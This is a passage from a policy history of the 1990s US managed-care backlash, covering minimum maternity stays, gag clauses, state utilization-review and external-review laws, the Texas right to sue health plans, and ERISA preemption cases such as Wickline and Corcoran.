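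Short maternity stays affected far more families. *The Politics of "Drive-Through Deliveries"* (Declercq and Simmes, 1997) reports that the average stay after a vaginal birth fell from 3.9 days in 1970 to 2.0 in 1993. By 1994, according to one study, 88 percent of maternity stays in the West lasted a day or less. Some hospitals had sent mothers home early since the 1940s to free beds, usually with nurses or midwives visiting afterward, and from the late 1960s some mothers wanted less time in the hospital. Insurers had not started the trend, but opponents in the 1990s objected that insurers were now shortening stays to save money.

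In May 1995, Maryland passed the first law requiring insurers to cover a minimum stay, and 20 states had acted within about a year. New policies adopted between 1930 and 1966 had taken an average of 18 years to spread that far.

The medical evidence was weak on both sides. Doctors' main concern was jaundice, which usually appears on the third or fourth day, so even newborns who stay a second day often go home before it appears. A study at an Ontario hospital found more readmissions for jaundice and dehydration as stays grew shorter, but American national figures showed no consistent trend. *Effects of a law against early postpartum discharge on newborn follow-up* later compared newborns' health before and after an HMO began an early-discharge program, and after a law required longer coverage. Neither change had a clear effect on emergency visits or rehospitalizations. The program had saved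 the HMO about $90 per delivery.

Hyman (1999), in *Drive-Through Deliveries*, therefore considers the case for these laws flimsy and the stories behind them "extraordinarily unrepresentative." He is probably right about most babies' health, but the dispute was also about who should decide when a mother went home. A mother could reasonably object to an insurer deciding this even if her baby would have been fine.

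Gag clauses, contract terms that supposedly stopped doctors from telling patients about treatments, were mainly a doctors' grievance. *The Changing Role of the Physician* (Riley, 1997) describes how U.S. Healthcare, a large HMO, ended Dr. Himmelstein's contract three days after he explained that it limited what he could say to patients. He then appeared on the *Donahue* talk show, and heavy coverage followed. In January 1996 the American Medical Association declared such clauses unethical and accused several large HMOs of using them. Relias Media's *Federal, state legislators take aim at HMOs* reports that after a doctor disputed in writing an HMO's judgment of a test, the HMO warned him that "pitting the HMO against its members" could jeopardize his relationship with the plan.

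GAO's *Managed Care* (1997) reviewed 1,150 contracts from 529 HMOs and found none that expressly barred doctors from discussing appropriate treatments. This does not prove the AMA wrong, because U.S. Healthcare and Humana had announced in 1996 that they were changing their contracts or would stop enforcing some clauses. Two-thirds of the HMOs also still had contract terms, such as bans on disparaging the plan, that some doctors took as a warning. Doctors told GAO that they seldom read their contracts carefully and spoke freely to patients anyway. They worried more about a plan's power to drop them, which could influence what they said even without a gag clause.

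By July 1997, 32 states had passed laws protecting doctors' conversations with patients. Yet in the Kaiser/Harvard survey a few weeks later, 58 percent of people had never heard of "gag rules for doctors." Legislators seem to have responded more to doctors than to the general public on this issue.

On May 30, 1996, Linda Peeno, a physician who had reviewed claims for several HMOs, told the House Commerce Committee that in 1987 she had caused a man's death by denying him an operation. PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for national health insurance, identifies the operation as a heart transplant and her employer as Humana. Peeno testified that the denial saved half a million dollars and advanced her career, and that she had learned to quiet any qualms by telling herself, "I am not denying care, I am only denying payment." She called medical necessity denials the "smart bomb of cost containment"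 and complained that doctors and members could rarely see the criteria in advance.

Peeno spoke late in the day, after the reporters and cameras had gone. Parts of her testimony are in the Congressional Record (1999) because Greg Ganske, an Iowa Republican and former reconstructive surgeon, read them to the House three years later while arguing for his own bill. One reviewer's account of one case cannot show how common such denials were. But her employer rewarded her for the denial, so it did not consider the decision a mistake.

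### How much the press contributed

The industry accused reporters of frightening the public with horror stories. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *New Study of Media Coverage of Managed Care Published in Health Affairs* (1998) summarizes how researchers from the foundation and a polling firm tested this claim on more than 2,100 news stories from January 1990 to June 1997. They counted the positive, negative and neutral references in each story, gave headlines double weight, and required a ratio of two to one before assigning a tone. They classed 64 percent of stories as neutral, 25 percent as critical and 11 percent as positive.

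Television news and newspapers' investigative series were much harsher. Fifty-five percent of network news stories were critical, as were 79 percent of stories in the newspaper series. Nine in ten television stories used an anecdote, and 28 percent used one that the researchers classed as "high drama," compared with only 2 percent of stories in the business press.

The share of media coverage that was critical of managed care rose from 12 percent in 1990 to 27 percent in 1993, before the campaigns over maternity stays and gag clauses, and was still only 28 percent in 1997. But the total amount of coverage grew sevenfold over the period, so people encountered far more critical stories in 1997 than in 1990, even though most coverage was still neutral.

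It is harder to say how much this changed people's minds. In the 1997 survey, 39 percent of those who thought managed care plans did a bad job cited their own experience as the main reason, 32 percent cited friends and family, and 22 percent cited the media. Those who thought the plans did a good job gave almost the same answers. But people are often poor judges of where their opinions come from, and friends may have been repeating stories they saw on television.

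Interviewers also described some of the news stories to half the sample. Two-thirds of this group thought HMOs often or sometimes held back on a child's cancer treatment, and 77 percent thought they often or sometimes refused to pay an emergency room bill because the patient had not called first. KFF concluded that people were generalizing from anecdotes. People had little other evidence, since nobody had published reliable figures on how often such things happened.

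### Whether patients were worse off

Outcome studies did not show that managed care was generally harming patients. Robert Miller and Harold Luft reviewed the research in 1997 and found as many statistically significant results favoring HMOs as favoring other plans. In their defense of managed care, Miller and Conko report that Medicare patients in HMOs received earlier diagnoses of several cancers.

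The same article also cites less reassuring results. A 1996 study of chronically ill people by John Ware and colleagues found that the physical health of elderly and poor patients was more than twice as likely to decline in HMOs as in fee-for-service plans. Other studies found that HMOs sometimes restricted access to specialists, with bad effects for some patients. An average over all members, most of them healthy, can easily miss harm to these groups. Because the fee-for-service plans in such comparisons often required prior authorization too, the studies cannot isolate the effect of review.

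Some popular complaints about managed care were wrong. The sociologist David Mechanic found that doctor visits had not become shorter, according to California Healthline's *Average Physician Office Visit Time Not Shortened, Study Says*. In *The Managed Care Backlash*, Mechanic (2001) argues that several of the main charges against managed care were incorrect or exaggerated. He attributes the backlash to lost trust, media coverage and explicit rationing, which means openly refusing care rather than quietly not offering it.

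The 1997 survey also points to a harm that outcome studies and denial rates would not easily detect. Among insured people who had used an emergency room in the past year, 23 percent reported a problem getting their plan to pay the bill. Another 123 insured people had thought they needed emergency care but stayed away, 41 percent of them mainly because they didn't expect their plan to pay. That is about 50 people, or 4 percent of everyone interviewed. Some may not have needed the care or may have been wrong about their coverage, but no insurer would have recorded a denial for any of them.

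Fear of a future refusal explains the polls better than past harm does. Most people are not seriously ill in any given year, as The American Prospect pointed out, so a good grade for a plan mostly reflects routine care. Robert Blendon, the Harvard professor who co-authored the 1997 survey, compared managed care to cheap airlines. Passengers will accept cramped seats, bad peanuts and delays to save money, he said, but not a greater chance of a crash (*Trim the Fat, Not the Bone*, The Pennsylvania Gazette). A low denial rate does little to calm this fear because people buy insurance largely for rare serious illness, when a denial would hurt them most.

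### Lack of choice and distrust of profit

Many people could not respond to this fear by changing plans. In the 1997 survey, 41 percent of insured people had been offered only one plan when they enrolled. Jacobson (2003), in *Who Killed Managed Care?*, cites a study of 827 Californians in which those with little or no choice were less satisfied, and notes that national studies generally had similar findings. Some of that research was by Gail Wilensky and Kenneth Thorpe, who wrote for a 1999 special issue of the *Journal of Health Politics, Policy and Law* on the backlash. Lack of choice may not fully explain the lower satisfaction, since employers who offer one plan may also offer a worse one.

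Marquis and colleagues found that HMO enrollment barely changed, with 39 percent of insured Americans in HMOs in 2001. Enrollment should have dropped if people had hated HMOs and been free to leave. Some members probably had no alternative, and others disliked HMOs in general but were satisfied with their own.

People distrusted the profit motives of traditional insurers as well as managed care plans. Seventy-two percent thought managed care's savings increased insurers' profits, and 49 percent thought the savings made care more affordable for people like themselves. But when interviewers asked whether various groups were looking out for their bottom line or serving "people like you," 54 percent chose the bottom line for managed care plans and 63 percent chose it for traditional insurers. California Healthline's *Managed Care* reports that Blendon called the mood "an anti-insurance company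 backlash." Since people were at least as cynical about traditional insurers, profit alone cannot explain why they feared managed care more. A more likely reason is that managed care plans had more visible control over which doctors and treatments patients could get.

### The industry's defense

Insurers could fairly argue that the old system had encouraged waste and that managed care had reduced it. A 1994 review by the Congressional Budget Office, which Miller and Conko cite, estimated that established review programs cut costs per member by 4 percent in otherwise conventional plans, and that the most tightly organized HMOs cut them by 11.6 percent. Growth in health spending per person slowed to about 2 percent a year between 1994 and 1996, according to *Current and future developments in managed care in the United States*.

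Not everyone credited managed care with the slowdown. In PNHP's *Lull in health inflation in mid-1990's explained by other factors* (2000), Kip Sullivan argues that studies crediting HMOs with greater efficiency contained basic errors, such as ignoring HMOs' higher administrative costs. Premium growth also slowed about as much in fee-for-service plans as in managed care plans. Something else may have been holding costs down, or conventional insurers may have been saving money by copying managed care's methods.

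Only 28 percent of the public thought that managed care had helped keep costs down. The Stanford economist Alain Enthoven, a leading advocate of managed care, gave one reason in Managed Care's *Consumers Dare You to Just Say 'No'*. Employees whose employers paid the premium, he said, did not realize that the money came out of their wages. Patients knew when their plan refused a scan, but they could not see how much higher their premiums would have been without review.

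### Who organized the opposition

Doctors were the most vocal opponents, and they had their own interests to protect. They had lost authority to reviewers, and some had lost income under capitation, which pays a doctor a fixed monthly sum per patient and leaves the doctor to cover any excess cost. Jacobson quotes Luft, who in the 1999 special issue described telephone approval as the "1-800-MOTHER-MAY-I model." Since the 1930s, the AMA had opposed letting anyone but physicians control medical decisions. Hyman suspects that doctors who backed the maternity-stay laws really wanted to restore their old dominance, and notes that the AMA's written testimony objected to any interference by plan employees in clinical decisions.

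Doctors' interests explain why they campaigned, and the public's greater trust in doctors than in plans helps explain why people believed them. In the 1997 survey, 69 percent of people thought doctors did a good job for consumers, twice the share who thought so of managed care plans. Among insured people, 30 percent worried that their doctor would put the plan's savings first, compared with 47 percent who worried that the plan itself would. Patients also met their doctors in person, and when a doctor blamed the plan for a delay, the patient often had no other source on what had happened.

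The AMA probably could not have won alone. Its political influence had been declining since the 1970s, and patients had no effective collective voice, despite groups such as Families USA and AARP. Politicians of both parties supplied much of the power that the AMA and patients lacked. The length of maternity stays was an especially easy issue for them to take up because it affected many families, produced vivid cases, and had a simple solution that cost the government almost nothing. The Senate bill had 52 cosponsors, from the liberal Edward Kennedy to the conservative Jesse Helms.

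Employers had reason to defend review because they had bought it to control their own costs. But they were competing for workers in a booming economy, and Jacobson argues that they gave in to employees' complaints by offering looser plans and did little to explain why costs needed controlling.

By 1998, attacking HMOs was popular. Audiences applauded when Helen Hunt's character in *As Good as It Gets* cursed her HMO, and Kennedy's staff asked whether Hunt would help promote his managed care bill. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Kaiser/Harvard Survey of Americans on the Consumer Protection Debate*, 77 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats supported consumer protection legislation. Republican support for letting patients sue their health plans had risen from 56 to 74 percent in eight months.

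## What the new statutes required, 1988 to 2001

State legislatures began regulating utilization review before the public campaigns against HMOs. Doctors and hospitals had complained that reviewers added to their paperwork and kept patients from necessary care. GAO reported that 28 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws in response by late 1992. These early laws governed how reviewers did their work. From 1995, legislatures increasingly regulated the health plans themselves, including what they had to cover and who settled disputes over denials.

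### Rules for reviewers

Connecticut's 1991 law shows what the early statutes required. A review company had to have procedures for notifying doctors or patients of its decisions, and a written description of how to appeal. It had to use written clinical criteria, update them periodically, and give doctors reasonable time to supply the information it needed. It could not give employees any financial incentive based on how many requests they denied.

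The rule on pay did not cover contracts, like those some firms had reported to GAO, under which clients paid the firm itself extra for savings. A company with such a contract could pay its nurses a flat salary and still profit from their refusals. A bill before the Alaska Senate that year would have banned those contracts too, according to a memorandum from the chair of the committee considering it (Sturgulewski, 1991).

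Written criteria can also be too strict. Families USA's *Hit and Miss* (1998), a consumer group's survey of state laws, cites a study of operations to insert ear tubes for chronic middle ear infections. One review criterion classed 80 percent of the operations as unwarranted, but expert physicians judged only 31 percent unwarranted. A company applying that criterion could have met every requirement that GAO lists for Connecticut.

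Some later rules had more effect because they specified what would happen if the reviewer failed to act. The amendment history in the Connecticut General Statutes' *Utilization review company minimum standards* (2011) shows that in 1997 the legislature barred companies from reversing an approval once the patient had received the care in reliance on it, provided the doctor's information was accurate. The legislature also addressed delay, which had previously favored the payer. If a hospital doctor requested an urgent review because discharge or delay could endanger the patient, and the company did not answer within three hours, the request now counted as approved.

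The 1997 amendments also required companies to send the state an annual report of their denials and the results of appeals. This gave regulators figures that GAO could previously get only through a voluntary questionnaire.

### The industry's own standards and its case against regulation

The review industry also tried to regulate itself. In March 1990 its trade association joined the American Medical Association, the American Hospital Association and others in founding the Utilization Review Accreditation Commission (URAC). The standards URAC published that November overlapped heavily with Connecticut's law. Reviewers had to be trained and licensed or certified, and physicians had to help write the criteria. If a physician upheld a denial on appeal, another in the same or a similar specialty had to be "reasonably available" to review the case. Two years later URAC had not defined that phrase,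 though in practice it seemed to mean a day or two.

Accreditation was voluntary and lasted two years. By October 1992 URAC had accredited 42 companies and rejected none, although six were correcting faults that would otherwise have led to rejection and three applicants had withdrawn. There may have been no rejections because weak companies fixed their problems or never applied, so the record is poor evidence that the standards were lax. The only penalty for not applying was going without the credential, while a state could revoke a company's license.

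The trade association and the Washington Business Group on Health, which represented employers, opposed state regulation. They argued that it would add costs and keep companies from improving their methods. Insurers told the Alaska senators about a study that the Health Insurance Association of America had commissioned from the Wyatt Company, a benefits consultant. Wyatt estimated that requiring local reviewers in the same specialty as the treating doctor would raise the administrative cost of review by 42.5 percent in the first year.

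That figure applied only to the cost of running review, not premiums, so the increase was less serious than it sounds. Aetna's regional medical director told the same senators that every dollar his company spent on review cut claims by ten dollars. If both numbers were right and the savings lasted, review would still have returned about seven dollars for each dollar spent.

The insurers' association had a better argument against requiring reviewers to share the treating doctor's specialty. If only a heart surgeon could review another heart surgeon's plan, it said, the reviewer would consider only surgery, while a cardiologist might suggest a safer nonsurgical treatment. Alaska also had fewer than 1,000 licensed physicians spread over more than 50 specialties, so a local specialist might well hesitate to overrule a colleague.

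In its 1989 report, an Institute of Medicine committee advised policymakers to use "caution" and made no recommendation on whether the field needed more oversight, although GAO lists the committee among the opponents of regulation. The committee warned that premature rules could lock in poor methods, and that purchasers might then replace review with something harsher, such as across-the-board cuts in benefits. It also warned that without oversight, a few bad companies could harm patients and discredit the rest. Among other things, it wanted the industry to adopt open criteria and clear appeals, which states later required by law.

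### How far each kind of law spread

State lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 bills on managed care in 1996 alone, according to Fuchs. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents the states' chief insurance regulators, drafted model laws that legislatures could copy. Many of the new statutes took some decisions away from health plans or changed the consequences plans faced for a denial, which the reviewer laws mostly had not done.

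The table groups the main devices by what they govern. The 1992 count comes from GAO, the 1997 counts from Fuchs, and the 1998 counts from Families USA. The later counts come from FindLaw's *Health Industry Alert* (1999) and Gugliemo (2000), in *Managed care reform*.

| What the law governs | Device | States with such a law |
|---|---|---|
| The result | Minimum maternity stay | 36 (1997) |
| The result | "Prudent layperson" rule for emergencies | 30 and D.C. (1998) |
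| The result | Direct access to obstetrician-gynecologists | 30 (1998) |
| The reviewer and the procedure | Qualifications, criteria, notice, deadlines | 28 and D.C. (1992) |
| The appeal | External review | 15 (1998), 31 and D.C. (1999), 37 and D.C. (2000) |
| The money | Any-willing-provider rule | 24 (1997) |
| The money | Ban on incentives for doctors to limit care | 19 (1998), 27 (2000) |
| The money | Prompt payment of claims | 38 (2000) |
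| The money | Right to sue the plan | 2 (1998), 7 (2000) |
| The information | Ban on gag clauses | 45 and D.C. (1998) |
| The information | Drug-list rules, mostly disclosure | 33 (1999) |

These counts are approximate because their definitions differ. Families USA left out external review laws that covered only experimental treatment or let a plan put its own employees on the panel, so the jump between 1998 and 1999 partly reflects a looser definition. Fuchs counted only six states with bans on doctors' incentives in August 1997, and new legislation probably does not explain all of the rise to 19 ten months later.

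Individual states varied just as much. Families USA checked for 13 protections in June 1998 and found 11 in Vermont, none in South Dakota, and four or fewer in most states.

### Laws that settled the result

Minimum-stay laws took one decision away from insurers. Before these laws, a plan might pay for one day in the hospital after a normal birth and require the doctor to justify a second. Under a typical statute, the plan had to cover at least 48 hours after a vaginal delivery and 96 after a cesarean if the doctor, in consultation with the mother, thought the time was needed, though she could still go home sooner.

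In 1996 Congress set the same minimums in the Newborns' and Mothers' Health Protection Act, which applied to plan years beginning in 1998 or later. The act also barred plans from requiring doctors to get authorization for a stay of that length. Unlike state laws, it covered self-insured employer plans as well as insurance policies.

A minimum-stay rule is easy to enforce because nobody has to estimate whether a particular mother needs the second day, but the plan must also pay when the extra day does no good. A legislature can write such a rule only for a situation it can name in advance. By 1997, 13 states had passed similar laws for mastectomies, with minimum stays ranging from 24 to 100 hours, but no legislature could do the same for every operation.

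The prudent layperson rule was more flexible. Some plans had required members to call for approval before going to an emergency room, or had refused to pay when the problem turned out to be minor. A man with chest pain had to guess whether he was having a heart attack or indigestion, and a wrong guess could leave him with the bill. Under the new rule, the plan had to pay, whatever the final diagnosis, if someone with average medical knowledge could reasonably have believed that the symptoms put the patient's health in serious jeopardy.

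Plans could still argue about what was reasonable, but they had to judge the patient by what he knew at the time. The rule was also meant to reassure people who would otherwise stay home for fear of the cost. Some states also regulated care after the emergency. In Texas, a plan had to approve or deny further treatment within an hour once the patient was stable.

Direct-access laws limited the role of the gatekeeper, the primary care doctor whose referral a patient needed before seeing a specialist. Most of these laws let women go straight to an obstetrician-gynecologist, at least for some visits. Fewer states helped people with serious or chronic illnesses. Twelve let a primary care doctor give a standing referral for repeated visits, and ten let a specialist act as the primary care doctor. These laws removed a step at which someone could say no, but the plan could still review an expensive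 operation that the specialist proposed.

### Information and money

Bans on gag clauses spread most widely, probably because they required plans to change so little, since GAO had found no express gag clauses. Still, a patient who never hears of a treatment cannot ask for it or appeal when the plan refuses. Some states, including Kansas, also protected doctors who argued a patient's case in the plan's own appeals process, which more directly addressed doctors' fear of losing a contract.

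Other disclosure laws helped patients after a denial. Maine required denial notices to give the main reason, explain how to appeal, and tell the patient how to request the clinical rationale and criteria for the decision. Rhode Island made plans supply their clinical guidelines to members on request, despite the industry's position that criteria were trade secrets. New York required plans to provide statistics on members' grievances. None of these laws required a plan to change a decision, but a patient who knows which criterion she failed can show that she meets it or that it is wrong.

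Laws against paying doctors to limit care varied more. Maryland outlawed a common arrangement in which the plan withheld part of a doctor's pay and released it only if spending on referrals stayed below a target. Most bans were vaguer, prohibiting incentives to withhold "medically necessary" care without specifying who decided what was necessary. They also generally exempted capitation, which gives a doctor a similar reason to economize.

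Any-willing-provider laws required a plan to accept any provider who agreed to the plan's terms, though many of these laws covered only pharmacies. They weakened the plan's bargaining position, since a pharmacy has less reason to offer a discount if the plan cannot send it customers by excluding its competitors. They did not govern decisions about individual patients.

Prompt-payment laws set deadlines for paying undisputed claims, from 15 working days in Georgia to 60 days in Michigan, and usually required interest on late payments. In New Mexico, where some doctors had reportedly waited more than 180 days, the medical society and the largest health plans wrote the bill together. Doctors cared a great deal about these laws. But the laws did not cover claims that a plan disputed as unnecessary, so they did little for a patient whose plan had refused treatment.

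### External review

States already required HMOs to hear members' complaints, and many had added deadlines and rules about who could decide those complaints. But a plan that heard its own appeals still had the same reasons to refuse as when it first denied coverage. External review sent the dispute to someone the plan did not employ.

Vermont's law was among the most thorough. Members could challenge a finding that care was unnecessary or experimental, a limit on a covered service, or a decision about a preexisting condition. The review organization contracted with the state, so it did not depend on plans for business. Its reviewers needed credentials in the relevant field and could have no conflict of interest. The plan paid for the review, apart from a small filing fee, and had to accept the result.

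In 17 states the decision bound only the plan, so a patient who lost could still pursue other remedies. In New Hampshire and Wisconsin it bound both the plan and the patient. Laws in Utah and Washington did not specify whom it bound.

Losing an external review costs the insurer money, but this does less to discourage unjustified denials when few patients appeal, and at first few did. FindLaw put the number of appeals in the largest states at fewer than 250 a year on average. A plan covering millions of people could treat so few cases as a minor expense, whatever their outcome.

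### Texas joins a right to sue to external review

Patients had long been able to sue doctors for malpractice, but suing a health plan was much harder. About half the states prohibited corporations from practicing medicine, and plans argued that they did not practice it and so could not commit malpractice. Most states also had no law letting patients sue a plan for delaying or denying care. If a plan refused a treatment and the patient was harmed, the doctor could be sued while the plan avoided a lawsuit.

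In May 1997 Texas became the first state to change this, with a law known as SB 386. Missouri had removed the obstacle about corporations and medicine, but only Texas also created a right to sue. The law had two main parts:

- **Liability.** An insurer, HMO or other managed care company had to use ordinary care when making treatment decisions, roughly the care that a reasonable organization of the same kind would take. If it failed to and the patient was harmed, the patient could sue for damages. The Texas Medical Association's *Summary of 1997 Managed Care and Consumer Protection Legislation* notes that employers were exempt.
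- **External review.** A patient could take a denial based on medical necessity to an independent review organization. Before suing, patients had to go through the plan's own appeals.

According to the analysis by the legislature's House Research Organization, HMOs had until then been exempt from most of the state's utilization review rules. The new law took effect on September 1, 1997, and applied only to later cases.

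The package of bills that included SB 386 passed both chambers by about four to one. Governor George W. Bush let it become law without his signature. Managed Care reports that he had worried about encouraging new lawsuits but said the independent review panel and the protections against frivolous suits had eased his concern. The package included both external review and liability, although a lawyer for the state's health plans told the magazine that the industry had wanted review as an alternative to liability.

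External review can get a patient treatment while it is still useful, but it does not help someone a denial has already injured. A lawsuit can compensate that person years later, and the threat of being sued gives the plan a reason to be careful with patients who never appeal.

Health plans had warned that a surge of lawsuits would raise premiums. FindLaw reports that by October 1999 patients had filed only a few suits under the law, and that members with grievances seemed to be using external review instead. In September 1998, a federal court had upheld the right to sue but struck down the law's external review provisions. Plans kept sending disputes to the review organizations voluntarily.

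The surge in lawsuits had not come in the first two years. It is harder to say whether the law made plans more careful. Malpractice cases take time, patients had to finish their appeals first, and Aetna's challenge left the law's future in doubt. Few suits could mean that plans feared being sued and so refused less care, or that patients rarely found a lawsuit worth the trouble.

If lawsuits were as rare as they seemed, damages alone would have changed an insurer's calculation only slightly. In the invented example used earlier, refusing needed care caused $40,000 in harm, of which the insurer bore $10,000, and the insurer gained by refusing whenever the chance of need was below 0.5. If one in 50 of the patients it wrongly refused now recovered the full $40,000 in court, its average cost per wrongful refusal would rise by $800, and its threshold for refusing would drop only to about 0.46.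 Legal fees, bad publicity and fear of an exceptional award could lower the threshold further.

Other states copied the combination. California passed both parts in 1999, to take effect in January 2001. In 2000, Arizona, Maine, Oklahoma and Washington passed liability laws, and Maine and Oklahoma required patients to go through external review before suing. Gugliemo recounts that this requirement and a cap on damages finally won over Maine's governor.

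Not all doctors wanted a right to sue health plans. Washington's medical association stayed neutral because it was reluctant to "open up a whole new arena for trial attorneys." It pressed instead for plans' medical directors to hold a state license, so that they would answer to the medical board like other doctors. Oklahoma's medical society supported liability only after legislators banned contract clauses that shifted a plan's liability onto its doctors.

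### Why self-insured plans escaped

Most of these laws did not protect people in self-insured plans, because ERISA lets states regulate insurance but not private employers' own benefit plans. States could not close this gap by classifying an employer that pays its workers' medical claims as an insurer, because under ERISA's deemer clause, no employee benefit plan "shall be deemed to be an insurance company."

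A state could therefore require an HMO to follow the prudent layperson rule in the policies it sold, but not in plans that employers funded themselves. By one estimate, about 65 percent of HMOs and PPOs offered products for self-insured employers in 1996. Two neighbors with the same company's name on their insurance cards could go to the same emergency room with the same chest pain, and state law would protect only one of them.

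Families USA estimated that 51 million people were in self-insured plans, which state protections did not cover. Fuchs also cites lower estimates of 35 million and 44 million. Employers with workers in several states defended the exemption, arguing that following 50 sets of rules would be costly and would discourage them from improving their plans. That was a reasonable argument for a single national standard, but Congress had set one for only a few subjects, such as maternity stays.

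The federal rules that did apply were written when disputes were mostly about bills for care already received. A plan had 90 days to decide a claim and another 60 to decide an appeal, and it did not have to offer outside review. By comparison, New Mexico gave reviewers 24 hours to decide on emergency care and seven days for everything else.

ERISA restricted the right to sue even more widely, because it also limited the remedies of people whose employers bought ordinary insurance. Families USA estimated that about 124 million people were affected. If one of them won in federal court, the plan had to provide the refused treatment or pay its cost, but owed nothing for the harm the patient had suffered in the meantime.

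## Lawsuits and the failed federal patients' bill of rights, 1986 to 2004

A patient may be harmed after a reviewer refuses to pay for care and the doctor gives in. The doctor can then blame the lack of money for treatment, while the payer can say it only declined a bill and left the medical decisions to the doctor. California judges moved toward a rule under which both could be held responsible. But federal judges held that ERISA barred most patients with private employer coverage from suing a payer for damages over refused coverage.

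### When the doctor gives in

In January 1977 Lois Wickline had surgery to replace a blocked section of the main artery supplying her legs. Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, had approved ten days in the hospital. She needed two more operations. Near the end of her stay her surgeon, Dr. Polonsky, asked for another eight days because he feared infection or clotting. The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Wickline v. State of California* (1986) describes in unusual detail how Medi-Cal handled that request.

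Medi-Cal's nurse could approve the extra days but could not refuse or reduce them. She thought eight was too many, so she called the state's physician consultants and reached a general surgeon on duty. He approved four days without seeing the written request and apparently without consulting a vascular specialist. He later had no memory of the case, but after looking at the form he said he would have presumed Wickline was recovering well because it mentioned no problem with her temperature, diet or bowels. Her lawyers replied that these signs had little to do with the circulation in her leg.

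Wickline's three doctors all knew they could ask again, but none did. Polonsky testified that he thought the consultants had the state's interest more in mind than the patient's. He discharged her when the four days ran out. At home her leg turned white, then gray, then blue, and nine days later she was back in the hospital, where Polonsky amputated it. He believed she would have kept the leg if she had stayed the full eight days. Another of her doctors testified that the discharge had not contributed to the loss.

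A jury found for Wickline, but the appeal judges reversed the verdict. Every medical witness had agreed that the discharge met the professional standard of the time, and the judges held that the treating doctors had made the decision to discharge themselves. They wrote that a physician who "complies without protest" with a payer's limits remains responsible for the patient, but that a payer could also be liable if defects in its cost controls led to bad medical decisions, for example if it arbitrarily ignored appeals.

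The California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association had backed Wickline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court to Rule on Claim That State Forced Amputation*. Medi-Cal's lawyers and supporters argued that making the state liable would undermine efforts to control costs. Doctors had an interest in the outcome because they now risked a malpractice suit if they accepted a payer's refusal and unpaid work if they fought it. A National Academies volume describes how the patient, given conflicting opinions by two medical professionals, had to choose between paying for care herself and accepting only what the payer would cover.

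The same division of the court narrowed *Wickline* four years later. Howard Wilson Jr. had entered a Los Angeles hospital in March 1983 with major depression, drug dependency and anorexia, and his doctor planned a stay of three to four weeks. After ten days a review firm, Western Medical, declined to approve a longer stay. The family could not afford the hospital, so Wilson went home. He killed himself on March 31.

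In *Wilson v. Blue Cross of So. California* (1990), the California Court of Appeal held that a jury could find the firm liable if its refusal was a "substantial factor" in the patient's death. Neither the doctor's decision to sign the discharge nor his failure to ask for reconsideration automatically cleared the firm. The court conceded that overbroad language in *Wickline* had misled the trial court.

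Wilson's family had unusually strong facts. His policy let the attending doctor decide whether he needed hospital care, for up to 30 days, and apparently did not provide for outside review. Western Medical had also applied Medicare's standards to a privately insured patient. The case went to trial, and the firm settled, so no jury verdict established what a reviewer owed in such a case.

### How ERISA replaced the state lawsuit

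Neither California case involved ERISA. Wickline was in a public program, and the *Wilson* judges treated the claims as ordinary state-law questions. By the time they ruled, the U.S. Supreme Court had made such suits much harder for people in private employer plans.

The plaintiff in *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux* (1987) had a disability plan through his employer. The insurer paid him for two years, then stopped and restarted his benefits several times. He sued under state law for compensatory and punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that ERISA, a federal law, preempted (overrode) the state law he relied on. It reasoned that Congress had deliberately left some remedies out of ERISA to balance workers' need for prompt and fair claims handling against the public interest in encouraging employers to offer benefits.

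The Congressional Research Service's *ERISA's Impact on Medical Malpractice and Negligence Claims Against Managed Care Plans* (2008) traces how this worked in a typical suit against a health plan:

1. The patient, or the family, sues in state court for negligence, malpractice or wrongful death.
2. The insurer moves the case to federal court. A defendant usually cannot do this merely because it has a defense under federal law. But in *Metropolitan Life v. Taylor*, which the justices decided on the same day as *Pilot Life*, they held that a claim for benefits from an ERISA plan is a federal claim even if the complaint mentions only state law.
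3. The federal judge decides whether the complaint is in substance about benefits that the plan should have provided. If it is, the state claim fails, and the patient has to sue under ERISA or drop the case.
4. A patient who wins under ERISA can get only the benefit the plan owed, along with reasonable attorney's fees and court costs. The judge cannot award damages to punish the insurer.

This limit matters less when the dispute is over a bill for care the patient has already received, because an order to pay the bill fixes most of the problem. When a plan refuses care in advance and the patient goes without it, there may be no bill to pay, and the benefit she was owed may be useless by the time she wins.

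### Corcoran and the missing remedy

Florence Corcoran, an employee of South Central Bell, had a high-risk pregnancy in 1989. The year before, her obstetrician had put her in the hospital late in another pregnancy and delivered the baby by cesarean when it went into distress. He wanted to monitor this pregnancy around the clock as well. Bell's self-insured plan used a review firm, United HealthCare, which decided that hospital care was unnecessary and approved home nursing for ten hours a day. Corcoran entered the hospital anyway but went home after nine days because the firm had not approved the stay. On October 25, while no nurse was on duty, the fetus went into distress and died.

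Corcoran and her husband sued United in Louisiana. United argued that it had only decided what the plan would pay for. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected part of that defense in *Corcoran v. United Healthcare, Inc.* (1992). United's own booklet promised that its doctors and nurses would assess the need for hospital care, and the judges concluded that United made medical decisions and gave medical advice. They also recognized that refusing coverage before treatment influences care far more than refusing a claim afterward. Insurers expected advance review to save money because patients would usually follow the payer's decision.

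The Corcorans still lost. ERISA preempted their claim because United had made its medical decision as part of deciding on benefits. The judges also worried that if each state set its own standard of care for reviewers, review would cost more and leave plans with less money for members' care.

The couple conceded that the plan had paid every covered medical expense they incurred, so they had no benefits to recover under ERISA. They also sought damages for emotional distress under the statute's clause allowing "other appropriate equitable relief," but the judges refused. The Corcorans therefore had "no remedy, state or federal, for what may have been a serious mistake."

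The judges called this troubling. They wrote that without liability, bad medical judgments would be "cost-free" to the plans that hired review firms, and those plans would have one less reason to look for a careful firm. They pointed out that ERISA predated this kind of review and suggested that Congress reconsider the law.

The earlier invented example of a $5,000 treatment shows how small the remaining deterrent was. If one in 50 wrongly refused patients sued under ERISA and won the cost of the treatment, the insurer would pay an average of $100 per wrongful refusal, plus some legal fees. If those patients could recover for all the harm under state law, the average would be $800. Apart from legal fees, an insurer that lost an ERISA suit would pay no more than if it had approved the treatment.

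### Bad treatment, refused payment and doctors' bonuses

ERISA still allowed some malpractice suits against health plans. In *Dukes v. U.S. Healthcare* (1995), another federal appeals court considered two deaths that families blamed on poor care by an HMO's doctors. The judges let the state suits proceed because they concerned the quality of care the patients had received, whereas the Corcorans' suit concerned care that United had refused to cover.

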